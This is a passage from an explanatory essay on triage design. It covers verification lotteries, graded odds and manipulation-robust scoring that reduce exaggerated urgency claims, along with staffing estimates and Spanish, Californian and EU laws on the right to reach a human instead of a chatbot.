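With no guaranteed chance, the helpline has to check every urgent claim it serves, because callers who would otherwise get nothing will falsely claim urgency if there is any chance they won't be checked. In the last row, the helpline needs no checks, but only because it no longer gives urgent callers priority.

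This condition does not depend on how badly people want to reach a human. In the earlier examples, callers exaggerated more when the stakes were higher because they weighed the value of reaching a human against their effort. Here they compare two chances of reaching a human, so that value cancels out.

### Two cutoffs and a lottery

The ideal rule would serve the m people with the greatest need. With too few checks, it breaks down, because the least needy person has no chance when honest and some chance when lying. A safer rule would check the k highest claims, serve those people, and raffle the other places. That keeps everyone honest but gives liars no chance at all, which is stricter than necessary. Erlanson and Kleiner's best rule uses up the slack by giving more places to people with high claims:

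1. Everyone states their need.
2. A person whose claim is above an upper cutoff is due a place if the claim is among the m highest.
3. A person whose claim falls between a lower and an upper cutoff is due a place only if the claim is among the k highest.
4. The organisation checks up to k of these people, chosen at random, and refuses anyone who lied.
5. A lottery distributes the remaining places among everyone else who hasn't lied, with odds that give each person below the lower cutoff the same overall chance, φ.

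Erlanson and Kleiner consider a case with three people, two places and one check, in which needs are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The cutoffs are about 0.35 and 0.45, and the guaranteed chance is 0.35. If the claims are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the two highest claimants are due the places, and one of them, chosen at random, is checked. If the claims are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, only the highest claimant is due a place, subject to a check, and the other two enter a lottery for the second place. On average the rule serves a total need of 1.223. A pure lottery would serve 1, and allocating the places with perfect knowledge of everyone's need would serve 1.25, so a single check achieves almost nine-tenths of the possible improvement.

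On the helpline with 1,000 callers and 200 slots, slots are scarcer and checks achieve less. Under the best rule, the guaranteed chance is at least (m − k)/n. With this many callers, it is almost exactly that, and the band between the two cutoffs nearly disappears. The table assumes faking takes no effort, so without checks the helpline would be the pure lottery described earlier.

| Checks a day | Guaranteed chance | Callers sure of a slot | Total need served |
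|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0 | 100 |
| 50 | 15% | 59 | 124 |
| 100 | 10% | 111 | 144 |
| 150 | 5% | 158 | 163 |
| 200 | 0% | 200 | 180 |

With 50 checks, the 59 neediest callers are guaranteed a slot, and each has an 85 percent chance of being checked. The other 941 callers enter a lottery for the remaining 141 slots, so a caller with a need of 0.9 has the same 15 percent chance as somebody who wants the opening hours. Half the ideal number of checks brings only a little more than half of the possible improvement.

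The rule also relies on callers not knowing what others have claimed that day. If a caller learned that 200 others had claims above the upper cutoff, they would know no slots were left for the lottery and would do better to lie and hope to escape a check. A recorded message about exceptionally high demand could therefore encourage callers to exaggerate, though nobody seems to have tested this.

### Gradual odds near the cutoff

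In Erlanson and Kleiner's model, callers can lie without effort, and only checks restrain them. Li and Qiu study the opposite case, where nobody can check claims, but exaggerating takes effort. They find that a large programme should randomise among people near the cutoff.

With a sharp cutoff, a small exaggeration can move a caller from no chance of a slot to a guaranteed one. If the odds rise gradually instead, a small exaggeration improves the caller's chance only slightly. On the original helpline, a slot is worth 1 and each unit of exaggeration takes 5 units of effort, so exaggerating by 0.1 takes 0.5. Callers have no reason to do this if it raises their chance of a slot by 50 percentage points or less.

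The helpline could guarantee a slot to everyone above 0.9, give none to anyone below 0.7, and give those in between a chance that rises steadily with their level. A caller at 0.75 would have a 25 percent chance and a caller at 0.85 a 75 percent chance. If the caller at 0.75 pretended to be at 0.85, the gain of 0.5 would equal the effort, so they might as well be honest. Callers higher up also benefit. Under the threshold of 1.0, a caller at 0.95 had to put 0.25 of effort into exaggerating, and now needs none.

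These odds fill all 200 slots and give 175 of them to the neediest 200 callers. The other 25 go to people with needs between 0.7 and 0.8, who are on average only 0.07 less needy than the people they displace. The total need served falls from 180 to 178, and the effort wasted on faking falls from 100 to zero.

As faking gets easier, the odds have to rise more gradually. The next table compares this approach with the pass-or-fail rule from the earlier example, on a scale that ends at 1.0.

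| Cost of faking, per unit | Slots to the neediest 200, pass or fail | Slots to the neediest 200, gradual odds | Chance for the neediest caller, gradual odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 175 | 100% |
| 2.5 | 141 | 150 | 100% |
| 1 | 89 | 106 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 40 | 56 | 30% |
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 20% |

The pass-or-fail rule wastes 100 units of effort in every row but the last, while gradual odds waste none. In the middle rows, gradual odds also lead to better choices. But a 63 percent chance of an answer for the sickest caller would be unacceptable in an emergency service. Typing an angry sentence takes little effort, so a rule based on tone belongs near the bottom of the table. Gradual odds suit signals that are hard to produce, such as a detailed account of a disputed payment.

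Under Li and Qiu's best rule, callers just above the randomised band may still have to exaggerate their claims to secure a place, depending on how much weight the organisation gives to people's effort. But within any one band of need, it is never best to randomise just enough to reduce exaggeration without ending it. In support, Li and Qiu cite work by Krishna and colleagues on university admissions in Turkey, which found that randomly assigning some seats to lower-scoring students would reduce stress overall.

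They leave open whether randomising is still best when some people can fake more easily than others. In that case, the helpline's odds fail to deter faking. A fluent caller who loses only 2.5 per unit could exaggerate from 0.7 to 0.9, lose 0.5, and be guaranteed a slot. To keep that caller honest, the odds would have to rise more gradually, over the range from 0.6 to 1.0, and another 25 slots would go to people outside the neediest 200.

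### Giving easily faked signals less weight

An organisation that scores people can also reduce gaming by giving less weight to signals people can fake. Frankel and Kartik show that it should give them even less weight than the data seem to justify.

In the equation from the earlier section, the signal combines need with gaming ability, and gaming increases with the weight the decision puts on the signal. Suppose need and gaming ability are unrelated and have equal variance, and set m, the general ease of manipulation, to 1. A designer who fits a model to data from people who aren't gaming the signal would give it a weight of 1.

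| Weight on the signal | How the designer arrives at it | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fits honest data and ignores gaming | 1.00 |
| 0.68 | Retrains until the weight stops changing | 0.32 |
| 0.59 | Anticipates gaming and commits to a lower weight | 0.29 |
| 0 | Ignores the signal | 1.00 |

Once people adjust their behavior to the naive weight, it does as badly as ignoring the signal. Retraining removes most of the error, and giving the signal slightly less weight than retraining sets removes a little more. Even a small reduction below the retrained weight discourages gaming, which makes the signals more accurate, while barely worsening the decisions for any given set of signals.

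Keeping the weight at 0.59 is hard because people game less at that level, and an analyst who studied the new data would conclude that the weight should be 0.74. Raising it would bring back the gaming. An organisation that retrains its gatekeeper automatically would make this mistake without anyone deciding to.

In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) tested a related method on people in Kenya who had money at stake. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners around Nairobi to install an app that recorded how they used their phones, but not what they said or wrote. The app imitated Kenyan lending apps, which use such records to decide who gets credit.

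In some weeks the app paid participants at random rates for changing a single behaviour, such as sending more texts, to measure how easily people could fake each behaviour. For each extra cent of reward per text, participants sent about 25 more texts a week. An extra cent for each person called during working hours raised the number of people they called by only about 0.5. Incoming messages and calls were harder to manipulate than outgoing ones because they depend on someone else. Participants at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it 2.5 times easier to change their behaviour than those at the 10th.

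The researchers then built two kinds of scoring rule. One used standard machine learning, and the other accounted for the measured difficulty of faking. In later weeks, participants could earn up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app classified them as, for example, having a high income. Some participants, chosen at random, saw the exact formula and a calculator for trying out different behaviour.

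In *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023), disclosing the formula reduced the accuracy of the standard rules by 17 percent on average and that of the robust rules by 6 percent. In the 2020 version, the losses were 23 and 8 percent, so the exact figures depend on the analysis, but the robust rules did better in both versions.

The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) compares the predicted errors of the standard and robust rules. For the income rules, the typical predicted error is $3.57 for the standard rule and $3.58 for the robust one while the formula is secret. Once people know the formula, the errors become $3.88 and $3.59. The robust rule therefore adds one cent of error if the formula stays secret and avoids 29 cents if it leaks. For the intelligence rules, the differences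 were tiny.

Even before anyone tried to game the system, phone use explained only about 2 percent of the variation in income and in intelligence. The method can protect a signal from manipulation, but it can't make a weak signal informative, and it needs some signals that are hard to fake. A helpline could copy the approach by paying volunteers to make a mild problem look urgent, then giving less weight to the signals they changed most easily. Surveys might be a cheaper start. In the appendix, researchers estimated how hard each behavior was to change by asking people how they would respond to hypothetical rewards. Those estimates reduced the income rule's error after disclosure to $3.64, but the same approach didn't help with intelligence.

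### Information that people can't change

Some useful information comes from sources other than the claimant. A bank knows whether the merchant behind a disputed charge has charged the customer before, and a clinic has the patient's records. *Costless Information and Costly Verification* (Kattwinkel and Knoepfle, 2023) studies an organisation that has a free signal of this kind and can learn the whole truth at a cost. The person it deals with wants the same answer whatever their situation.

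A simple cutoff is best. If the free signal is favourable enough, the person gets what they want; otherwise, the default answer is no. The organisation does just as well if everyone can see its signal, because people can't alter it.

A bank that worked this way could immediately escalate any dispute that its own records supported. It could tell other customers what the records showed and let them ask for a check if they disagreed. Customers with false claims would have little reason to ask, because the check would expose them. However, new customers and patients who seldom see a doctor have the thinnest records, so they would have to ask for checks more often.

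### Where triage breaks the assumptions

The models of Ben-Porath, Erlanson and their colleagues assume that checks never err and that a liar loses the place. Both assumptions are doubtful in triage. Let d be the chance that a check catches a lie, and r the chance that a liar who gets caught still reaches a human. The truthfulness condition becomes

A ≥ (P − φ) / (d(1 − r)).

In the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, perfect checks required an A of 0.6. If checks catch only 80 percent of lies, as the detector in the last section did, A rises to 0.75, or five-sixths of the urgent claimants served. If the same checks wrongly reject 10 percent of genuine claims, about 75 of every 1,000 genuine urgent claimants lose their place.

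Penalties are a bigger problem in medicine. A patient who invents chest pain to get an appointment may turn out to have pneumonia, and no decent clinic would refuse treatment as a punishment. It might instead give the exaggerator the 0.3 chance of being seen that an honest patient would have had. The condition then requires an A of 1.07, which is impossible, since only 0.9 of urgent claimants get a place. Even if the clinic checked all of them, it would have to raise the guaranteed chance to about 0.64 to make honesty the better choice.

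Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017), in *Optimal Allocation With Ex Post Verification And Limited Penalties*, find that allocation should also be more random when penalties are weak. When many people compete for one prize, the best rule shortlists everyone above a threshold and some people below it, then picks the winner at random. People with modest claims still have a chance of winning, so they lose less by being honest.

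The models also assume that a check is no trouble for the person being checked, but honest people often have to find documents, wait for a call or describe something painful to a stranger. Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne (2026), in *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents*, show how this burden can lead people to claim too little. They study the division of an estate too small to pay every claim, but the same reasoning applies to a specialist's time.

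When two patients need more than the 60 minutes a specialist has, an ancient rule called the Contested Garment gives each patient half a minute more for every extra minute they claim. Patients will claim their full need only if proving each true minute takes less effort than half a minute with the specialist is worth to them, and they won't exaggerate if each false minute takes more effort than that. This rule gives the clinic the widest possible range of workable proof requirements. Under the more common method of dividing time in proportion to claims, honesty is guaranteed only if proving a true claim takes no effort. The best available range narrows as the number of claimants grows. With ten, proving a true minute can take at most as much effort as a tenth of a minute is worth, while claiming a false one must take at least as much as nine-tenths of a minute is worth.

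Callers can also try again. In the models, each person makes one claim, but a caller with a 15 percent guaranteed chance who calls five times has a 56 percent chance of getting through at least once. A guaranteed chance therefore has to apply to each person and problem rather than to each call. Enforcing that requires some form of identification, which may deter people who have reason to fear it. Callers also arrive one after another through the day, whereas Erlanson and Kleiner's rule compares all the claims at once. Erlanson and Kleiner mention sequential arrivals as a question for later work.

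### A short look for many callers

In these models, checking a claim is separate from awarding the prize. A funding agency, for example, can audit an application without giving the applicant a grant. In triage, a conversation with a human is often the only good way to check a claim, and it is also what the caller wanted. When it is, checks use the same staff hours as slots, so an organisation with 200 slots can't simply add 50 checks.

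One way around this is to split human attention into two stages. Staff first look briefly at many cases, just long enough to judge how serious each is, and then talk at length with the few people who need it most. None of the models above includes this arrangement, and none of the experiments tests it, so what follows is an inference.

Suppose each of the helpline's 200 slots is a 12-minute conversation, or 2,400 staff minutes a day in total. In the worst case, faking has no downside and all 1,000 callers say their problem is urgent. The helpline draws names at random for a brief look, then gives its remaining time to the neediest people it has seen. The table shows the best number of looks for each length of look, assuming every look is accurate.

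| Length of a look | Callers who get one | Long conversations | Total need served |
|---|---|---|---|
| No looks, pure lottery | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| 30 seconds | 686 | 171 | 150 |
| 1 minute | 480 | 160 | 133 |
| 2 minutes | 333 | 144 | 113 |
| 3 minutes | 267 | 133 | 100 |

A one-minute look raises the total need served by a third, even though it takes up the time of 40 conversations. At three minutes, a quarter of the length of a full conversation, the advantage disappears. The arrangement therefore works only if people can recognise serious cases quickly. Reading a written request may take 30 seconds, but listening to a frightened caller usually takes longer. At curl, even a first look at a security report could take hours.

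Under this arrangement every caller has a guaranteed chance of being checked, 48 percent in the one-minute version, whatever they say and however they say it. This helps people who understate their distress and would never reach a threshold based on tone. It also makes punishing exaggeration unnecessary, because after an accurate check the clinic gives a caller who exaggerated the same treatment as an honest caller with the same problem. The randomly chosen cases would also give the organisation the unbiased sample it needs to retrain its gatekeeper.

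Even with a lottery for one-minute looks, just over half of the callers with the most serious problems would get no human attention that day. An organisation with any trustworthy signal should therefore send cases with strong evidence of an emergency straight to a person and use the lottery for the rest. Callers can still fake a red-flag symptom, but a brief look at every such claim would catch some of the fakes. If 100 callers a day claimed an emergency, checking each for one minute would take about as long as eight conversations.

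Callers may also value the minute-long look itself, since someone with a quick question might get an answer. That is a good outcome, but it gives people with trivial problems a reason to enter the draw. Tone, accent and fluency can also easily sway staff when they judge in a hurry. An organisation could test for this by holding full conversations with a random sample of the callers whose cases it had set aside and counting how many cases turned out to be serious.

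Staff at some general practices already read every online request before deciding who gets an appointment, but they don't usually draw lots or guarantee anyone a minimum chance. A practice could alternate weekly between its usual system and a lottery that gives every patient a minimum chance, with clinicians assessing a random sample of patients under both. This would test whether patients exaggerate less when an honest answer still gives them a chance of being seen.

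## Direct routes to a human, deliberate friction and legal rights

A lottery gives callers who claim no urgency a chance of reaching a person. A direct route goes further by connecting anyone who asks to a human within a known time, without any assessment of how much they need one. Anger can then do no more than shorten the wait.

On the original helpline, reaching a human was worth 1 and reaching the bot was worth 0, so callers had reason to exaggerate by up to 0.2. Suppose an honest request now leads to a human after a short wait, which is worth 0.9. Feigning urgency can then gain a caller only 0.1, enough to justify an exaggeration of 0.02. Some callers will still swear at the bot, because swearing takes almost no effort, but they will do less harm to other callers. Under the old rule, an exaggerator could keep an honest caller from getting any help that day. With ten people answering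 12-minute calls, a caller who jumps the queue delays each person they pass by about 1.2 minutes, which is how often someone becomes free on average.

Taking calls strictly in order of arrival would remove even this reward, but a caller with a real emergency would wait as long as everyone else.

### What a direct route takes in staff hours

The helpline's 200 conversations took 40 staff hours a day, which four people could provide over a ten-hour day. Suppose the helpline lets anyone ask for a human, and 400 of the 1,000 callers do so while the rest are content with the bot. The conversations would then take 80 hours a day. Eight people would not be enough, because calls arrive unevenly and staff can't make up the time they lose in a lull. The table uses a standard queueing formula, which assumes that calls arrive at random and vary widely in length, and that nobody hangs up.

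| People on duty | Staff hours a day | Average wait | Answered within 3 minutes | Answered within 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90 | 7.8 minutes | 49% | 81% |
| 10 | 100 | 2.5 minutes | 75% | 97% |
| 11 | 110 | 1.0 minute | 88% | 99% |
| 12 | 120 | 0.4 minutes | 95% | Over 99% |

A reliable direct route to a human would therefore need two to three times the helpline's current staff. Fewer failed conversations might offset some of the extra staffing, since Alibaba's workers did better when they took over from the AI early.

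The weakest assumption here is the number of people who would ask for a person. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) cites a company's survey of 594 consumers, in which 81 percent said they would rather wait a minute or more for a person than use an AI assistant immediately. At that rate, the helpline would get 810 requests a day and need at least 17 people on duty. But only about 13 percent of all respondents said they would wait 11 minutes or more, so demand would presumably fall as the wait grew. People may also be less patient on a real call than in a survey.

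Demand also varies from hour to hour, and Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) objects that fixed response times ignore these ordinary swings. In its example, if calls rose by a quarter and stayed at that level, the average wait with 12 people on duty would go from 0.4 to 2.7 minutes, and only 73 percent of callers would get an answer within three minutes. With 10 people on duty, the queue would keep growing until the rush ended.

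If the helpline announces a right to speak to a human but keeps four people on duty, 400 callers still compete for 200 conversations. The wait grows until half of them give up, so the callers who get through are the most patient rather than the angriest.

Organisations that have restored human contact don't seem to have published how this affected exaggeration. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, had promoted its AI assistant as doing the work of hundreds of agents. By May 2025 it was recruiting people again, and its chief executive told Bloomberg that month that customers should always be able to reach a human. That August the Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed 45 job cuts linked to a new voice bot, after the staff union said calls were increasing. Both cases suggest that automation left more work for people than the companies had expected.

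Some field-office workers at the US Social Security Administration moved to the phone line in 2025. They could not serve visitors while answering calls, so part of the queue may have shifted from the phone to the office.

### When hassle screens well

Some organisations deliberately make a human harder to reach by requiring long forms, waits on hold or appointments. Economists call such a hurdle an ordeal. Unlike a fee, it raises no money. In *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982) argued that a programme can sometimes do more for the needy by making its help less convenient. This works only if the ordeal puts off people with little need and the benefit of better targeting outweighs the burden on those who go through with it.

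Suppose 400 people want 200 slots to speak to a human. Half have a serious problem and value a slot at 1, and half have a minor one and value a slot at 0.2. The organisation can draw lots, or it can require a long form that imposes a burden of 0.2 on each applicant, just enough to put off the people with minor problems.

| Rule | Serious cases served | Minor cases served | Total benefit minus burden |
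|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery, no form | 100 | 100 | 120 |
| Form that everyone can manage | 200 | 0 | 160 |
| Same form, but half the serious cases can't manage it | 100 | 0 | 80 |

In the last row, the form serves no more serious cases than the lottery did and leaves 100 slots empty. Even a form that everyone can complete beats the lottery only if people with minor problems value reaching a human less than a third as much as people with serious problems do. Otherwise the form has to be so tedious that the burden on the serious cases cancels out the gain.

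Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, studied the effects of closing Social Security field offices that had helped people apply for disability benefits. In the surrounding areas, applications fell by 10 percent, but the number of people receiving benefits fell by 16 percent. If 50 of every 100 applicants had previously succeeded, there would now be 90 applicants and 42 awards. Some awards may have been lost because the remaining applicants had less help and filed weaker claims. Either way, the closures kept out many people who qualified under the programme's rules.

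The effects were largest for people with moderately severe conditions and little education. Crowding at neighbouring offices seemed to matter more than the longer journey. This suggests that a wait can screen people badly even if the organisation never meant it as a test.

Other field experiments found that ordeals can screen out less needy people. Alatas and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Targeting*, found that an Indonesian cash programme reached poorer people when villagers had to apply than when officials enrolled them automatically using the same asset test. Richer villagers mostly didn't apply because they expected to fail the test. Making the application more burdensome didn't improve targeting further. In *Take-Up and Targeting*, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019) offered information, with or without help applying, to older Americans who probably qualified for food benefits. Enrolment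 rose from 6 percent to 11 percent with information alone and to 18 percent with both. The people who enrolled because of the offer were better off and healthier than those who enrolled without it, which means the programme's ordinary hassle had been deterring less needy people.

These were benefit programmes, and none used a bot to control access, but the Indonesian result still suggests how friction might work in triage. A short form can discourage false claims if people expect somebody to check their answers, whereas extra pages that nobody checks mainly test people's stamina. If a clinic gets fewer requests after lengthening its form, it knows the form deters people, but it would have to follow up the patients who gave up to learn whether it deterred the right people.

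Callbacks are a gentler form of friction because callers keep their place without staying on the line. Offering a choice between holding now and a callback tomorrow could separate urgent problems from minor ones without asking anyone to describe their distress. But callbacks suit people with a private phone and a predictable day. They fail when the person is asleep or at work, as happened to some users of NHS 111 online.

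A Catalan law published in Spain's official gazette (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2025) provides that public offices can never make prior appointments mandatory and may offer them only to improve in-person service. This removes one hurdle, but if the number of staff stays the same, some people will wait in the office instead of at home.

### The right to reach a person

Spain and California have both passed laws that give customers a direct route to a human, with compliance deadlines a few days apart. Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Ley 10/2025, de 26 de diciembre* (2025) contains the Spanish rules, and the law firm Monlex (2026) gives the deadline. CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) contains the text of the Californian law.

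| | Spain | California |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Large companies, and providers of basic services such as energy and transport | Businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Time to reach a human | 95 percent of requests, "on average", in under 3 minutes | A good-faith effort to connect within 15 minutes, or to give an appointment within one business day |
| Enforcement | Consumer authorities, with regular outside audits | Public prosecutors only, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for later ones |
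| Companies must comply from | 28 December 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Spain's law comes closer to removing the reward for gaming triage. Companies that use a bot must offer a human from the start and at any point in the conversation, and they may not cut callers off because the wait is long. A dissatisfied caller can also ask for a supervisor, who must take over within three minutes or call back the same working day. If companies comply, a typical caller saves only a few minutes by faking anger.

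The three-minute limit is ambiguous, however, because it could apply to individual waits or to an average. If 80 of 100 callers wait one minute, 15 wait 12 minutes and 5 wait an hour, the fastest 95 wait an average of 2.7 minutes. That might satisfy the rule, even though a fifth of the callers waited much longer than three minutes. The helpline in the example would need 12 people on duty if the limit applies to individual waits, but only ten for an average of three minutes. Financial and telecoms companies follow their own sector's rules first.

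Older and disabled callers get priority on the phone in Spain. Age is hard to fake when the company has a date of birth on file. Under the rules on accessible service, the law presumes that customers are vulnerable if they say so, which spares them from having to prove a disability. If companies also accept a caller's word when they give phone priority, some people will make false claims. They would gain little if everyone waited no more than three minutes, so the general guarantee of a short wait also discourages abuse of the priority rule.

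California's law does less to remove the reward for sounding angry. A customer can ask for an agent through "commonly understood commands", so saying "agent" should be enough to start the time limit. But the company can then offer either an immediate conversation or an appointment on the next business day, and the law doesn't specify which customers get which. A company could therefore comply while connecting angry customers at once and making calm ones wait until the next business day. It could also steer customers towards email, web forms or voicemail, where the 15-minute limit doesn't apply.

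Business groups had wanted a weaker law. CalChamber (2026), California's chamber of commerce, warned in May of significant operational and compliance costs. In June it asked legislators to reconsider the time limits and to let automated systems address a problem before a human becomes necessary. Letting the bot try first has some merit when the bot is good, but a compulsory attempt is also an ordeal, and it is hardest on people whose problem the bot can't understand. The bill's sponsor, a communications workers' union, had its own interest in more human jobs.

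An earlier version of the bill set a five-minute limit. The final version accepts "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" as a good-faith effort, which leaves a lot of room for prosecutors to dispute what complies. It also exempts hospitals when they communicate about health care. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had named health care, along with disputed debts and legal rights, as an area where endless loops of automated replies are especially harmful.

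Software companies are adapting their products to the new rules. According to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026), Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are adding handovers to a person, and Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. This makes handovers cheaper for businesses that use Zendesk, but it also gives Zendesk a financial reason to design a bot that keeps customers from reaching a person.

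The United States has no equivalent federal law. In 2025, two senators proposed letting callers demand a transfer to a human, but the Senate committee's analysis described federal efforts as unsuccessful as of June 2026. In *Every customer should have the right to reach a human*, Elliott (2026) contrasted the states' progress with federal inaction.

An EU directive adopted in 2023, which member states had to apply from June 2026, gives some consumers a right to reach a human. Those who deal with a chatbot or similar tool when buying financial services at a distance can ask for a human before they sign the contract, and afterwards only "in justified cases". Before signing, the right helps people whom companies already want to talk to, since they may be about to buy. Existing customers again have an incentive to exaggerate, because they have to persuade someone that their case is justified.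 In July 2026, Irish media reported a new and broader European right. *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot* (Wilson, 2026) described it as covering shoppers, and *New law gives consumers right to speak to human instead of chatbot* (Meath Chronicle, 2026) described it as covering shopping by phone. The European Commission has also consulted on human contact in customer service for its planned Digital Fairness Act, which could go further than the directive.

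### Automated decisions and high-risk triage

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may still make them when they are necessary for a contract, when the person explicitly consents, or when a specific law allows them. In the first two cases, the organisation must let the person obtain human intervention, explain their side and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on health data.

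Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions, probably doesn't cover a longer wait on a phone line, but it could cover a refusal of benefits or urgent care. It may still apply if a person formally approves the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that SCHUFA's credit scores could count as automated decisions if lenders relied heavily on them, and the same reasoning might apply to a triage score that staff nearly always follow.

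This right mostly moves the queue for a human to a later stage, since people have to know about the right and ask for a review after the software has refused them. If 5 percent of the 800 callers whom the helpline turns away each day asked for a 12-minute review, the reviews would take eight hours, a fifth of its current staff time. Some of those callers would have serious problems but show few signs of urgency, and a review would give them a second chance that doesn't depend on sounding desperate. The Digital Services Act similarly bars platforms from leaving appeals against removals to software alone.

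The EU's AI Act regulates the quality of triage. Its list of high-risk uses, in Annex III, includes software that classifies emergency calls, sets priorities for sending police, firefighters or ambulances, or triages patients in emergency health care. Providers of these systems will have to manage risks, keep records, meet accuracy standards and make human oversight possible. If a system keeps learning after launch, they will also have to limit the risk that its biased outputs distort its future inputs, as happens when a triage system retrains on its own escalations.

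Most of this is not yet in force. These obligations were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. For AI in regulated products, which can include symptom checkers that count as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. A system already in use by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private clinic could therefore keep an old triage system outside the rules for years, and would have a reason not to redesign it.

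The boundaries of emergency triage are also uncertain. A form that sorts patients for routine appointments may not count, although some people who fill it in have emergencies. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) noted in July that the Commission's guidelines on which systems are high-risk were still in draft.

The list includes emotion recognition but not ordinary customer-service bots. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, which would cover software that detects anger in the sound of a caller's voice but not in a typed message. Since August 2026, organisations have had to tell people when they use emotion recognition on them. Companies that rate callers' tone of voice for emotion must therefore disclose it, but the requirement does not cover rating their wording alone.

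None of the AI Act's requirements reduces what a patient gains by falsely claiming chest pain. Better software might detect more false claims, and human oversight might help some honest patients whom the software ranks too low, but both would take up the time of the clinicians patients are waiting to see.
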